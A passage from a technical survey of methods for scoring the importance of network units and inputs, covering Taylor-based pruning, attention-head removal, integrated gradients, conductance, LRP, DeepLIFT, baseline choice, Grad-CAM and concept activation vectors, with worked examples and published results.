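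Another solution is to include the next term of the Taylor series, which approximates a function from its derivatives at one point. In the example with a target of 7.1, the second derivative of the squared error with respect to the gate of $h_1$ is $2 \times 9^2 = 162$. Half of that is 81, and adding the first-order estimate of 1.8 gives 82.8, the exact relevance.

Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, took this approach in 1989, for individual weights rather than units. If the weights change by small amounts $\delta w_k$, the error changes by approximately

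$$\delta E \approx \sum_k g_k\,\delta w_k + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k H_{kk}\,\delta w_k^2 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq k} H_{jk}\,\delta w_j\,\delta w_k$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives. They dropped the first sum because the network was already trained. They dropped the last one, which describes how weights interact, because the Hessian of their network had about 6.5 million entries. Deleting a weight means $\delta w_k = -w_k$, which leaves a score of $\frac{1}{2} H_{kk} w_k^2$ for each weight. Computing the diagonal entries $H_{kk}$ takes about as much work as computing the gradient.

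Their digit recogniser had 2,578 adjustable parameters. The scores predicted the rise in error well until they had deleted about 800 parameters, or 30 percent. With retraining, they could delete about 1,500 with almost no loss of performance. Deleting the smallest weights first raised the error considerably more than deleting the lowest-scoring ones.

They also used the scores to redesign an earlier, larger network, and found they could remove its entire second-to-last layer. The squared error on the training set rose tenfold, but the network misclassified slightly fewer test digits, so whether the layer mattered depended on how performance was measured.

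Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, accounted for the interactions between weights by using the full Hessian. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, also adjusts the remaining weights whenever it deletes one. They reported that Optimal Brain Damage often removes the wrong weights. They compared both methods with deletion by weight size on networks trained to compute XOR, which is on when exactly one of two inputs is on, and found that only Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted the correct weights every time.

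In their textbook *Neural Smithing*, Reed and Marks (1999) objected that a Taylor series is reliable only for small changes, and deleting a weight may not be one. When they checked the Optimal Brain Damage scores on a small network, low scores predicted the effect of deletion fairly well. The predictions got worse after they pruned part of the network, even when they retrained it and recomputed the scores.

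### Filters in image networks

Deleting scattered weights doesn't necessarily make a network run faster, because computer hardware works best on regular blocks of numbers. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, therefore removed whole feature maps, and they went back to first derivatives to choose them. For a feature map with $M$ activations $z_m$, their score on one image is

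$$\Theta = \left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_m z_m\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial z_m}\right|$$

which they averaged over images. Apart from the factor $1/M$, this is the absolute value of the derivative with respect to a gate on the whole map. They called it the Taylor criterion.

Training makes the derivatives cancel across the dataset without making each one zero, so taking the absolute value for each image before averaging avoids the problem with trained networks. For example, if a gate derivative is 1 on half of the images and $-1$ on the other half, its average is zero but its average absolute value is 1.

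Theis, Korshunova and colleagues (2018), in *Faster Gaze Prediction With Dense Networks and Fisher Pruning*, gave a theoretical reason for a very similar score. If a network is trained on the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the right answer, and its probabilities match the data, the average squared first derivative equals the second derivative. They could therefore estimate the second-order term in Optimal Brain Damage as half the average squared gate derivative, without computing second derivatives. In their own comparison, the two scores performed about equally well.

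Molchanov and colleagues tested the Taylor criterion against exact ablation. They removed each of the 4,224 feature maps in turn from a VGG16 network that they had trained further to recognise 200 bird species, and ranked the maps by the change in error. They then compared this ranking with the one each criterion gave, using rank correlation, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relation. Within layers, the average correlation with exact ablation was 0.73 for the Taylor criterion, 0.59 for Optimal Brain Damage, 0.56 for average activation and 0.27 for weight size.

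The raw Taylor scores were not comparable between layers. Their correlation across the whole network was 0.14, and it rose to 0.73 after the scores were rescaled within each layer. The advantage also disappeared on AlexNet, an older network trained on ImageNet, where the Taylor criterion and Optimal Brain Damage both scored 0.58 within layers and weight size scored 0.57.

In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) solved the problem of scale by squaring the derivative with respect to a gate fixed at 1, an idea they credited to Mozer. In three ImageNet classifiers, the squared derivative's rank correlation with exact ablation across all layers was 0.965 for ResNet-101, 0.999 for a version of VGG11 and 0.932 for DenseNet-201. The correlations for weight size were 0.587, 0.812 and 0.300.

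These results depended on where they put the gate. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each feature map to a standard mean and spread. For one group of layers in a smaller network, the correlation was 0.955 when the gate came after this step and 0.275 when it came before. This is probably because, if a gate before the step halves a feature map, the rescaling restores it. The derivative is then close to zero, even though setting the gate to zero would remove the map.

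They used these scores to cut 30 percent of ResNet-101's parameters and 40 percent of its computation, which lowered its accuracy by 0.02 percentage points. First-order scores like these became the standard choice. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) calls the first-order Taylor expansion the most common way to estimate a change in loss, and *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) still uses it.

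### Attention heads in transformers

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and combine information from different words. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiplied the output of each head by a mask $\xi_h$, which is a gate by another name. They scored each head by

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\mathrm{Att}_h(x)^\top\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\,\mathrm{Att}_h(x)}\right|$$

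Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, $\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$ is the head's output and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over inputs. The output is a vector, so the product of activation and gradient is a dot product. They pointed out that the score is equivalent to the Taylor criterion of 2016.

They first removed heads one at a time, without using the score. In an English-to-French translation model, they tested the 96 heads through which words in the source sentence attend to one another. Removing a head changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount in only 8 cases, and in 4 of those the quality improved.

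They then removed heads several at a time, starting with the lowest scores. They could remove about 20 percent of the heads in the translation model and 40 percent of those in BERT before performance dropped noticeably, and beyond that it fell sharply. Ranking heads by the gate derivative even worked better than ranking them by the measured effect of removing each one alone.

The translation model was most sensitive to losing the heads that connect the output sentence to the source sentence. Removing more than 60 percent of these made its performance collapse. With only a fifth of the heads that attend within one sentence, it still scored about 30 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 36 for the full model.

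### When two units do the same job

Heads that are dispensable one at a time may not be dispensable together. The simplest case is a network with two hidden units, both at 1, and the output

$$y = \min(1,\; h_1 + h_2)$$

The sum is 2, well above the cap of 1, so a small change to either gate has no effect on $y$ and both gate derivatives are 0. Removing either $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone leaves $y = \min(1, 1) = 1$, but removing both takes $y$ to 0. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses an equivalent example with two inputs.

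Here the gate derivative correctly predicts that removing either unit alone changes nothing, but neither the derivative nor single-unit ablation reveals that the output depends on the pair. Taking absolute values or squares doesn't help, since every derivative is zero. Second derivatives, including the interactions that Optimal Brain Surgeon keeps, are also zero because the output is constant around this point.

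A different failure occurs with a single unit, when $y = \min(1, h_1)$ and $h_1 = 2$. The gate derivative is again 0, but removing the unit takes $y$ from 1 to 0, so ablation detects an effect that the derivative misses. Methods that add up derivatives along a path from a baseline, such as conductance, can give a nonzero value in both cases, because $y$ rises with the units early in the path.

Recomputing the scores after each removal partly fixes this problem for pruning. Once $h_1$ is gone, any reduction in the gate of $h_2$ lowers $y$, so a new score can show that $h_2$ has become essential. When Molchanov and colleagues removed 10,000 units from ResNet-101 in one step, the error rate after further training was 25.3 percent. It was 24.6 percent when they removed units in small batches and recomputed the scores between batches.

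Another option is to adjust all the gates together. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) did this for translation models, training the gates by gradient descent with a penalty on the number of heads left on. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) notes that most of the surviving heads had recognisable functions, such as attending to rare words, whereas studies that held the other heads fixed mostly found no strong link between a head's importance and whether its function was recognisable. But if the heads change too much during this training, they no longer correspond one to one with the original heads, and their importance may not tell us which heads mattered in the original network.

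## Attribution along a path, and the problem of saturation

In the previous section's example of saturation, $y = \min(1, h_1)$ with $h_1 = 2$, the gate derivative is 0 even though removing the unit changes the output from 1 to 0.

However, the slope is 1 as $h_1$ rises from 0 to 1 and 0 as it rises from 1 to 2, so its average over the path is 1/2. Multiplying this average by the change in $h_1$, which is 2, gives 1, the whole change in the output.

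Path methods apply this remedy to entire networks. They add up gradients along a path from a reference input called the baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed the best-known path method, integrated gradients, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. For a network $f$, an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, the attribution of input $i$ is

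$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x(\alpha)\big)\,d\alpha, \qquad x(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, $x(\alpha)$ moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient along that line.

The attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. By the chain rule, the sum of $(x_i - x'_i)\,\partial f/\partial x_i$ over all inputs is the rate at which $f$ changes with $\alpha$. Integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change in $f$.

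In the small network at $(4, 1)$, gradient times input gave 4 and $-5$, which add up to $-1$, but the output is 7. Integrated gradients fixes this mismatch. With a baseline of $(0, 0)$, where the output is 0, the path is $(4\alpha, \alpha)$. The first hidden unit receives $3\alpha$ and is on throughout. The second receives $5\alpha - 4$ and switches on at $\alpha = 0.8$. The gradient is therefore $(3, -3)$ for the first 80 percent of the path and $(1, -5)$ for the rest, so its average is $(2.6, -3.4)$. Multiplying by the changes in the inputs, 4 and 1, gives attributions of 10.4 and $-3.4$, which add up to 7.

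In practice, a program adds up gradients at evenly spaced points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5 percent of the integral, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. If the attributions don't add up to the change in the output, as completeness requires, there are too few points. Passing this check doesn't mean the shares are sensible, because crediting the whole change to one arbitrary input would also pass.

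The attributions revealed a design fault in a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein. Several atoms in one molecule received identical attributions even though they were bonded to different atoms. The network didn't fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs, so it couldn't tell these atoms apart.

#### Why a straight line

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for their method from axioms because they had found no experiment that could separate faults in an attribution method from faults in the network or the effects of feeding it unnatural images. One axiom says that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and give different outputs, that feature must receive a nonzero attribution. Plain gradients violate this axiom when the network is saturated. Another axiom says that two networks that compute the same function must receive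 the same attributions.

Any path from the baseline to the input gives a method that satisfies both axioms. Economists had already studied such methods for sharing the cost of a joint project, and integrated gradients corresponds to a cost-sharing rule that Aumann and Shapley published in 1974. The straight line is the only single path that always gives equal attributions to two interchangeable inputs with equal values.

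Averages over several paths can also treat interchangeable inputs equally. The Shapley–Shubik method switches the inputs one at a time from their baseline to their actual values and averages the results over every possible order. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$, it gives each input 1/2. Integrated gradients gives the whole output to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller input along the entire path. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. Shrikumar and colleagues, in their 2017 paper on DeepLIFT, called it misleading to credit only one input, since the output would be zero without the other.

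### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended integrated gradients to hidden units. The conductance of a unit is the part of the attribution that flows through it. For a slice $f(x) = g(h(x))$ with hidden layer $z = h(x)$, the chain rule writes the gradient at the input as a sum over hidden units. Conductance keeps the term for one unit $j$:

$$C_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha, \qquad C_j = \sum_i C_{ij}$$

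The program evaluates both derivatives at $x(\alpha)$. $C_{ij}$ is the share of input $i$ that passes through unit $j$, and $C_j$ is the unit's total conductance. For the small network at $(4, 1)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$, these are:

| | Through $h_1$ | Through $h_2$ | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| From $x_1$ | 12 | −1.6 | 10.4 |
| From $x_2$ | −3 | −0.4 | −3.4 |
| Conductance | 9 | −2 | 7 |

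The bottom row adds up to the change in the output, and the same holds for any slice:

$$\sum_j C_j = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \sum_j \frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha = f(x) - f(x')$$

The first step changes the order of the sums, the second applies the chain rule, and the third uses the completeness of integrated gradients. The proof requires the output to depend on the input only through this layer. If a connection skips the layer, the conductances leave out its contribution to the output.

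#### Three toy cases

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with two other measures on networks with a single hidden unit $z$. One was gradient times activation. The other was internal influence, which averages the gradient at the hidden unit over a distribution of inputs, here the points on the path. The baseline is $x = 0$ in every case, and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number:

| | Saturation | Overshoot | Sign |
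|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit | $z = 2x$ | $z = x$ | $z = -x$ |
| Output | $\min(z, 1)$ | $\max(z - 1, 0)$ | $z$ |
| Input | 1 | $1 + \varepsilon$ | 1 |
| Change in output | 1 | $\varepsilon$ | −1 |
| Gradient times activation | 0 | $1 + \varepsilon$ | −1 |
| Internal influence | 0.5 | $\varepsilon/(1 + \varepsilon)$ | 1 |
| Conductance | 1 | $\varepsilon$ | −1 |

The first two columns contain corrections of misprints in the paper. The paper gives $\max(z, 1)$ for saturation, but that function has a slope of 1 at $z = 2$, so the unit would not be saturated. It gives an input of $1 - \varepsilon$ for overshoot, but there the gradient is 0 and gradient times activation is correctly 0. Just above the threshold, the gradient jumps to 1 and gradient times activation exceeds 1, although the output has barely risen.

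The third case is less damaging to internal influence than Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest. Internal influence measures how sensitive the output is to $z$, and it is correctly positive because raising $z$ raises the output. Conductance is negative because it measures what $z$ contributed to the change in output, and the fall in $z$ from 0 to $-1$ lowered the output.

### Tests on trained networks

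Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with three other measures on an Inception network, an image classifier with 5,484 filters in the layers they studied. For each of 100 ImageNet photographs, they took the ten filters that each measure ranked highest, removed them one at a time, and recorded the drop in the predicted class's score. The correlation between the measure and this drop was 0.92 for gradient times activation, 0.79 for conductance, 0.487 for internal influence and 0.07 for activation.

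They discounted the last figure because removing one filter at a time is almost the same as computing a gradient over a finite step, so the test favours gradient times activation. This is a fair point, but it also means that someone who wants to know the effect of removing one filter has little reason to prefer conductance, which requires more computation.

Dhamdhere and colleagues also tested removing several filters together. On average, it took only 3.7 of the filters with the highest conductance to change the network's prediction. For three of the 100 photographs, it took more than ten, with a maximum of 16. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only 5 photographs. They gave no such figure for gradient times activation, the strongest competing method.

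They also tested whether each measure could find filters that identify a class. They chose four sets of five ImageNet classes, such as five kinds of boat, and selected the filters with the highest scores on about 30 training images per class. They then trained a simple linear classifier to tell the five classes apart using only those filters. Its average accuracy, in percent, was:

| Filters selected | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
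|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 68.85 | 81.58 | 85.99 | 87.79 |
| Gradient times activation | 56.94 | 76.01 | 79.74 | 84.39 |
| Internal influence | 48.50 | 62.23 | 71.37 | 72.50 |
| Activation | 46.52 | 48.51 | 55.81 | 60.45 |

Conductance did best at every size, though its lead over gradient times activation shrank from 12 points to 3. The test set had only about 20 images per class. The test also measures whether a filter carries information about the class, which doesn't prove that the original network relied on it.

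In a second network, which judges whether a review is positive or negative, the correlation with single-filter ablation was 0.88 for conductance, 0.99 for gradient times activation and $-0.43$ for internal influence. Internal influence leaves out the size and direction of the change in each unit's activation along the path. Dhamdhere and colleagues traced the negative correlation to this omission, because the network's word vectors had mostly negative values.

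Nearly all of the 256 filters contributed to either positive or negative sentiment, but not both. Dhamdhere and colleagues also looked for filters with high conductance for "not bad", then searched about 4,000 sentences for others where the same filters had high conductance. They found phrases such as "never boring" and "almost never fails", so these filters seem to detect negation in general. The filters for "not good" were less specific, since they also responded to some sentences without a negation.

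### A cheaper formula for conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues used only 100 photographs because their program scaled badly. Their formula contains the full Jacobian of the hidden layer, $\partial z_j/\partial x_i$ for every input $i$ and hidden unit $j$, at every point on the path.

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the full Jacobian is unnecessary. Since $x_i - x'_i$ is the rate at which $x_i$ changes with $\alpha$, summing over the inputs gives the rate at which the hidden unit changes:

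$$\sum_i \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - x'_i) = \frac{dz_j}{d\alpha} \quad\text{and therefore}\quad C_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\,\frac{dz_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

The second formula is the general form of integrated gradients for an arbitrary path, applied to the hidden layer instead of the input. They named it neuron integrated gradients. To compute it, a program runs the network at $n$ points on the path and adds up

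$$C_j \approx \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x^{(k)})}{\partial z_j}\,\Big(z_j(x^{(k)}) - z_j(x^{(k-1)})\Big)$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the $k$th point. A backward pass at each point gives the derivatives for all the units in the layer, and the differences between successive activations replace the Jacobian.

When the input moves in a straight line, the hidden layer usually follows a curved path, and this affects each unit's conductance. Suppose $y = \min(1, h_1 + h_2)$, where $h_1$ rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path and $h_2$ rises from 0 to 1 in the second half. The output reaches 1 before $h_2$ turns on, so $h_1$ has a conductance of 1 and $h_2$ has 0. On a straight path through the hidden layer, each would receive 1/2. A unit that could replace another can therefore have zero conductance just because it turned on later.

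### Rules that replace the derivative

Averaging gradients takes many passes through the network. Two other methods compute contributions in a single backward pass by changing the backward calculation at each nonlinear function.

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the output score and divide it among the units below, layer by layer, until they reach the pixels. In the basic rule, each unit $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ in proportion to what the units below supplied:

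$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{p_j}\,R_j$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of a unit below, $w_{ij}$ is the weight connecting it to unit $j$, and $p_j$ is the pre-activation of unit $j$, including its bias. The total relevance stays constant from layer to layer except for the share that goes to the biases. The ratio can become very large when $p_j$ is close to zero, so a common variant, $\varepsilon$-LRP, moves the denominator slightly away from zero.

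DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, uses differences from a baseline instead. It runs the network on both the baseline and the input, then divides the change in the output among the changes in the units below. Its basic rule for nonlinear functions is called Rescale.

Ancona and colleagues proved that both methods are ordinary backpropagation with a different slope at each nonlinear function $\sigma$. After the backward pass, $\varepsilon$-LRP multiplies the result by the input, and DeepLIFT multiplies it by the difference between the input and the baseline. If $p$ is a unit's pre-activation on the input and $p'$ is its pre-activation on the baseline, the slopes are

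$$\text{gradient: } \sigma'(p), \qquad \varepsilon\text{-LRP: } \frac{\sigma(p)}{p}, \qquad \text{DeepLIFT: } \frac{\sigma(p) - \sigma(p')}{p - p'}$$

In the small network, $h_2$ has a pre-activation of 1 at $(4, 1)$ and $-4$ at the baseline $(0, 0)$, so its slopes differ:

| | Slope at $h_2$ | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 | 4 | −5 | −1 |
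| $\varepsilon$-LRP | 1/1 = 1 | 4 | −5 | −1 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 1/5 = 0.2 | 10.4 | −3.4 | 7 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.2 on average | 10.4 | −3.4 | 7 |

For a ReLU, $\sigma(p)/p$ is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, which matches the slope. In ReLU networks, $\varepsilon$-LRP is therefore the same as gradient times input and does not solve saturation. It fails differently with sigmoids, because a sigmoid is 0.5 at $p = 0$ and the ratio therefore grows without limit near zero. Ancona and colleagues found that a few inputs then received most of the attribution.

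DeepLIFT matches integrated gradients exactly here because there is only one hidden layer. The pre-activation of $h_2$ rises at a constant rate from $-4$ to 1, so the average slope of $h_2$ along the path is its total rise divided by 5. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves that the Rescale rule equals integrated gradients at each individual layer. With several layers the two methods can differ, because DeepLIFT multiplies the layers' average slopes, while integrated gradients averages the product of the slopes. Ancona and colleagues still found a very high correlation between the two methods in most networks. The exceptions were networks that multiply activations together, such as LSTMs, where DeepLIFT's attributions no longer add up to the change in the output.

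DeepLIFT also breaks the axiom that networks computing the same function must receive the same attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues give this pair:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The two networks give equal outputs for every input. At $(3, 1)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$, the Rescale rule gives 1.5 and $-0.5$ for the first network but 2 and $-1$ for the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and $-0.5$ for both. Whether the difference under Rescale is a fault depends on the purpose, since someone studying a network's internal computation may want attributions that reflect it.

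#### Separating positive and negative contributions

Shrikumar and colleagues designed a second DeepLIFT rule, RevealCancel, for cases such as $\min(x_1, x_2)$. It measures the effect of a unit's positive inputs with and without the negative ones and averages the two results, then does the same for the negative inputs. This gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ equal credit.

They tested it on artificial DNA sequences containing two short patterns that proteins bind to, TAL1 and GATA1. One of the network's outputs was meant to predict whether both patterns were present. Integrated gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes gave TAL1 no positive attribution in sequences that contained both. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer fixed this, but using it in every layer also made the attributions noisier.

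In 2018, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje compared DeepLIFT with neuron integrated gradients on hidden units. They used a digit classifier with a black image as the baseline. In each of its two convolutional layers, they chose the 10 percent of units whose activations differed most from their baseline values and reset them to those values. The error is the average gap between the true change in the output and the sum of the units' contributions:

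| | Error, first layer | Error, second layer | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron integrated gradients, 10 points | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 s |
| Neuron integrated gradients, 100 points | 458.5 | 255.7 | 1,083 s |
| Gradient times difference from baseline | 457.3 | 255.3 | 14 s |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale only | 454.4 | 255.1 | 14 s |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel in fully connected layers | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15 s |

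Integrating along a path did no better than a single gradient here. The 2017 DeepLIFT paper had found that saturation seemed uncommon on these digits, so they are a poor test of a method meant to correct it. The large improvement in the second layer came from RevealCancel. Better batching could have shortened the runtime of neuron integrated gradients.

### The choice of baseline

All these contributions except those of $\varepsilon$-LRP depend on a baseline that the researcher picks. In the small network at $(4, 1)$, the attribution of $x_2$ is $-3.4$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$. With a baseline of $(2, 1)$ it is 0, because $x_2$ doesn't change along the path. The same change of baseline lowers the conductance of $h_1$ from 9 to 6.

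Critics say the dependence on a baseline makes the results arbitrary. *FRInGe* (2026) calls the baseline "not a benign implementation detail" because different baselines can produce qualitatively different explanations. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), point out that each choice of baseline implicitly assumes what it means for a feature to be missing.

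A black image is an especially doubtful way to represent missing information. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) notes that black pixels in a photograph receive almost no attribution because they barely differ from the baseline. The attribution could therefore leave out a black cat even when the network's prediction is "cat". Conductance has the same problem. If a hidden unit receives only pixels that are black in both the photograph and the baseline, its activation never changes along the path and its conductance is zero, even if it detects black fur and the prediction depends on it.

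Part of the objection applies to every measure of contribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls dependence on a baseline mathematically necessary, because attributions divide up a change in the output, and a change needs a starting point. On this view, choosing a baseline is part of defining what to measure. Shrikumar and colleagues advised researchers to ask what they want to measure differences against. For images of digits, they used black because it is the background color. For DNA, they used the average frequencies of the four letters.

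When no neutral input exists to serve as a baseline, one option is expected gradients, which averages the attributions over many baselines drawn from a reference distribution, usually the training data. No single baseline then determines the result, but the researcher still has to choose the distribution.

The inputs along the path can also cause problems. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that a straight path from an all-zero baseline can pass through inputs unlike anything in the training data, where training does not constrain the gradients. A blurred copy of the input can be a better starting point if the path from it stays among realistic inputs.

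Another solution is to test candidate baselines on the network. Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2024) did this in *Which Neurons Matter in IR?*, which applies neuron integrated gradients to MonoBERT, a transformer that judges whether a passage is relevant to a search query. They wanted a baseline that left the model undecided, so they measured the average gap between its probabilities for "relevant" and "non-relevant" on 1,000 inputs. The gap was 1 for the original text, 0.67 when they replaced every word vector with zeros, and 0.21 when they replaced every word with a padding token, which normally fills unused space. They chose the padding tokens, although a gap of 0.21 is still not neutral.

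They used 100 points per path to rank the model's units by contribution to the "non-relevant" answer. Removing the top 1 percent lowered a standard measure of ranking quality by 52 percent on the collection the model was trained on, and by an average of 48 percent on five others. Removing the same number of random units from the same layers changed the measure by less than 1 percent. The main conclusions held with a baseline from earlier work, but the largest effects of removal were smaller and the important units were more concentrated in the middle layers.

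## From single units to directions: Grad-CAM, concept vectors and layer-to-layer attribution

A pattern such as "striped" usually involves many hidden units, and the output's derivatives with respect to single units don't directly show what happens when those units change together. In the small network, the output's gradient at the hidden layer is $(3, -2)$, so the output is sensitive to both units. But if $h_1$ rises by 0.2 and $h_2$ by 0.3, the output changes by $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$.

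The directional derivative measures the effect of such a joint change. For a slice $f(x) = g(h(x))$ and a vector $v$ of length 1 in the hidden layer, it is

$$\nabla g(z) \cdot v = \sum_j v_j\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}$$

The derivative with respect to a single unit is the special case in which $v$ is 1 for that unit and 0 for the rest. Once the gradient is known, computing the derivative along any direction takes only a dot product.

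### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) combines the feature maps of the last convolutional layer into a heatmap of the image regions that support a class. It uses this layer because the layer's units respond to things like object parts, and the layer still preserves their locations in the image.

The first step is to average the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over all $Z$ positions of each feature map $A^k$:

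$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The program then multiplies each map by its weight $\alpha_k^c$, adds up the maps and keeps the positive part:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Before the ReLU, the heatmap's value at a position is the dot product of the weights and the channel activations there. The weights therefore define one direction across the channels, which Grad-CAM uses at every position. Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because negative values probably belong to other classes, and the heatmaps located objects less well without it.

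Grad-CAM differs from gradient times activation because it averages the gradients over positions. Suppose a feature map has two positions, with activations of 4 and 0 and gradients of 1 and 3. Its weight is the average gradient, 2, so it adds $2 \times 4 = 8$ to the heatmap at the first position, where gradient times activation would give 4. The value is larger because the average includes the gradient of 3 at the second position, even though the activation there is 0.

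The two agree, up to a constant factor, in networks that average each feature map and compute class scores as weighted sums of these averages, because the gradient is then the same at every position in a map. An earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM), works only on such networks, so most classifiers need to be modified and retrained before it can be used.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether the heatmaps locate objects in ImageNet photographs. They kept the points above 15 percent of a heatmap's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. These are the error rates in percent:

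| | Localisation, one guess | Localisation, five guesses | Classification, one guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient, VGG16 | 61.12 | 51.46 | 30.38 |
| Grad-CAM, VGG16 | 56.51 | 46.41 | 30.38 |
| CAM, modified VGG16 | 57.20 | 45.14 | 33.40 |

Grad-CAM clearly beat the input gradient on the same network. When only one guess is allowed, its small lead over CAM comes from better classification, because an answer counts as correct only if both the class and the box are right. Among the photographs that each network classified correctly, the box was right for 62 percent with Grad-CAM and 64 percent with CAM. Grad-CAM's advantage is that it needs no retraining.

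For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the Grad-CAM heatmap for "cat" covers only the cat. But the heatmap for VGG16 has only 14 by 14 points, so Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied it by the guided backpropagation picture to add detail. That detail is weak evidence about the class, since guided backpropagation hardly responds to the choice of class.

### Concept activation vectors

A heatmap that covers a zebra's flank doesn't show whether the stripes, the colour or the shape mattered. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a method for testing a concept that the researcher chooses.

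The researcher collects images that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random images. The network turns both sets into activations at one hidden layer, and a linear classifier learns to tell them apart. The concept activation vector $v_C$ is the vector of length 1 at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept images. The directional derivative $S_C(x) = \nabla g(h(x)) \cdot v_C$ then measures how fast the class score rises as the activations move in that direction. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which this derivative is positive:

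$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_C(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

where $X_k$ is the set of images of class $k$.

Take a hidden layer with two units. The random images have activations scattered evenly around $(1, 1)$, and the striped images have activations scattered in the same way around $(4, 5)$. The best boundary is at right angles to the line between the two centres, so $v_C = (3, 4)/5 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Let the zebra score be $y = 2z_1 - 7\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2 - 3)$. For four zebra photographs, the calculation is:

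| Activations | Zebra score | Gradient | Derivative along $v_C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | 10 | (2, 0) | 1.2 |
| (4, 2) | 8 | (2, 0) | 1.2 |
| (3, 2) | 6 | (2, 0) | 1.2 |
| (4, 4) | 1 | (2, −7) | −4.4 |

Three of the four derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

A classifier trained on two sets of random images also produces a vector, which is meaningless but can still have an extreme score. In the example, the direction $(0.8, -0.6)$ gives a positive derivative for all four photographs and a score of 1, while the opposite direction gives 0. Kim and colleagues therefore retrained the concept vector many times, typically 500, with different random images, and tested whether the average score differed significantly from 0.5. *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) reports that the published code instead compares the scores with those of vectors trained on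 random images.

The Jacobian lens also reads a hidden layer along directions, but it derives them from an averaged Jacobian instead of example images.

#### Zebras, captions and retinas

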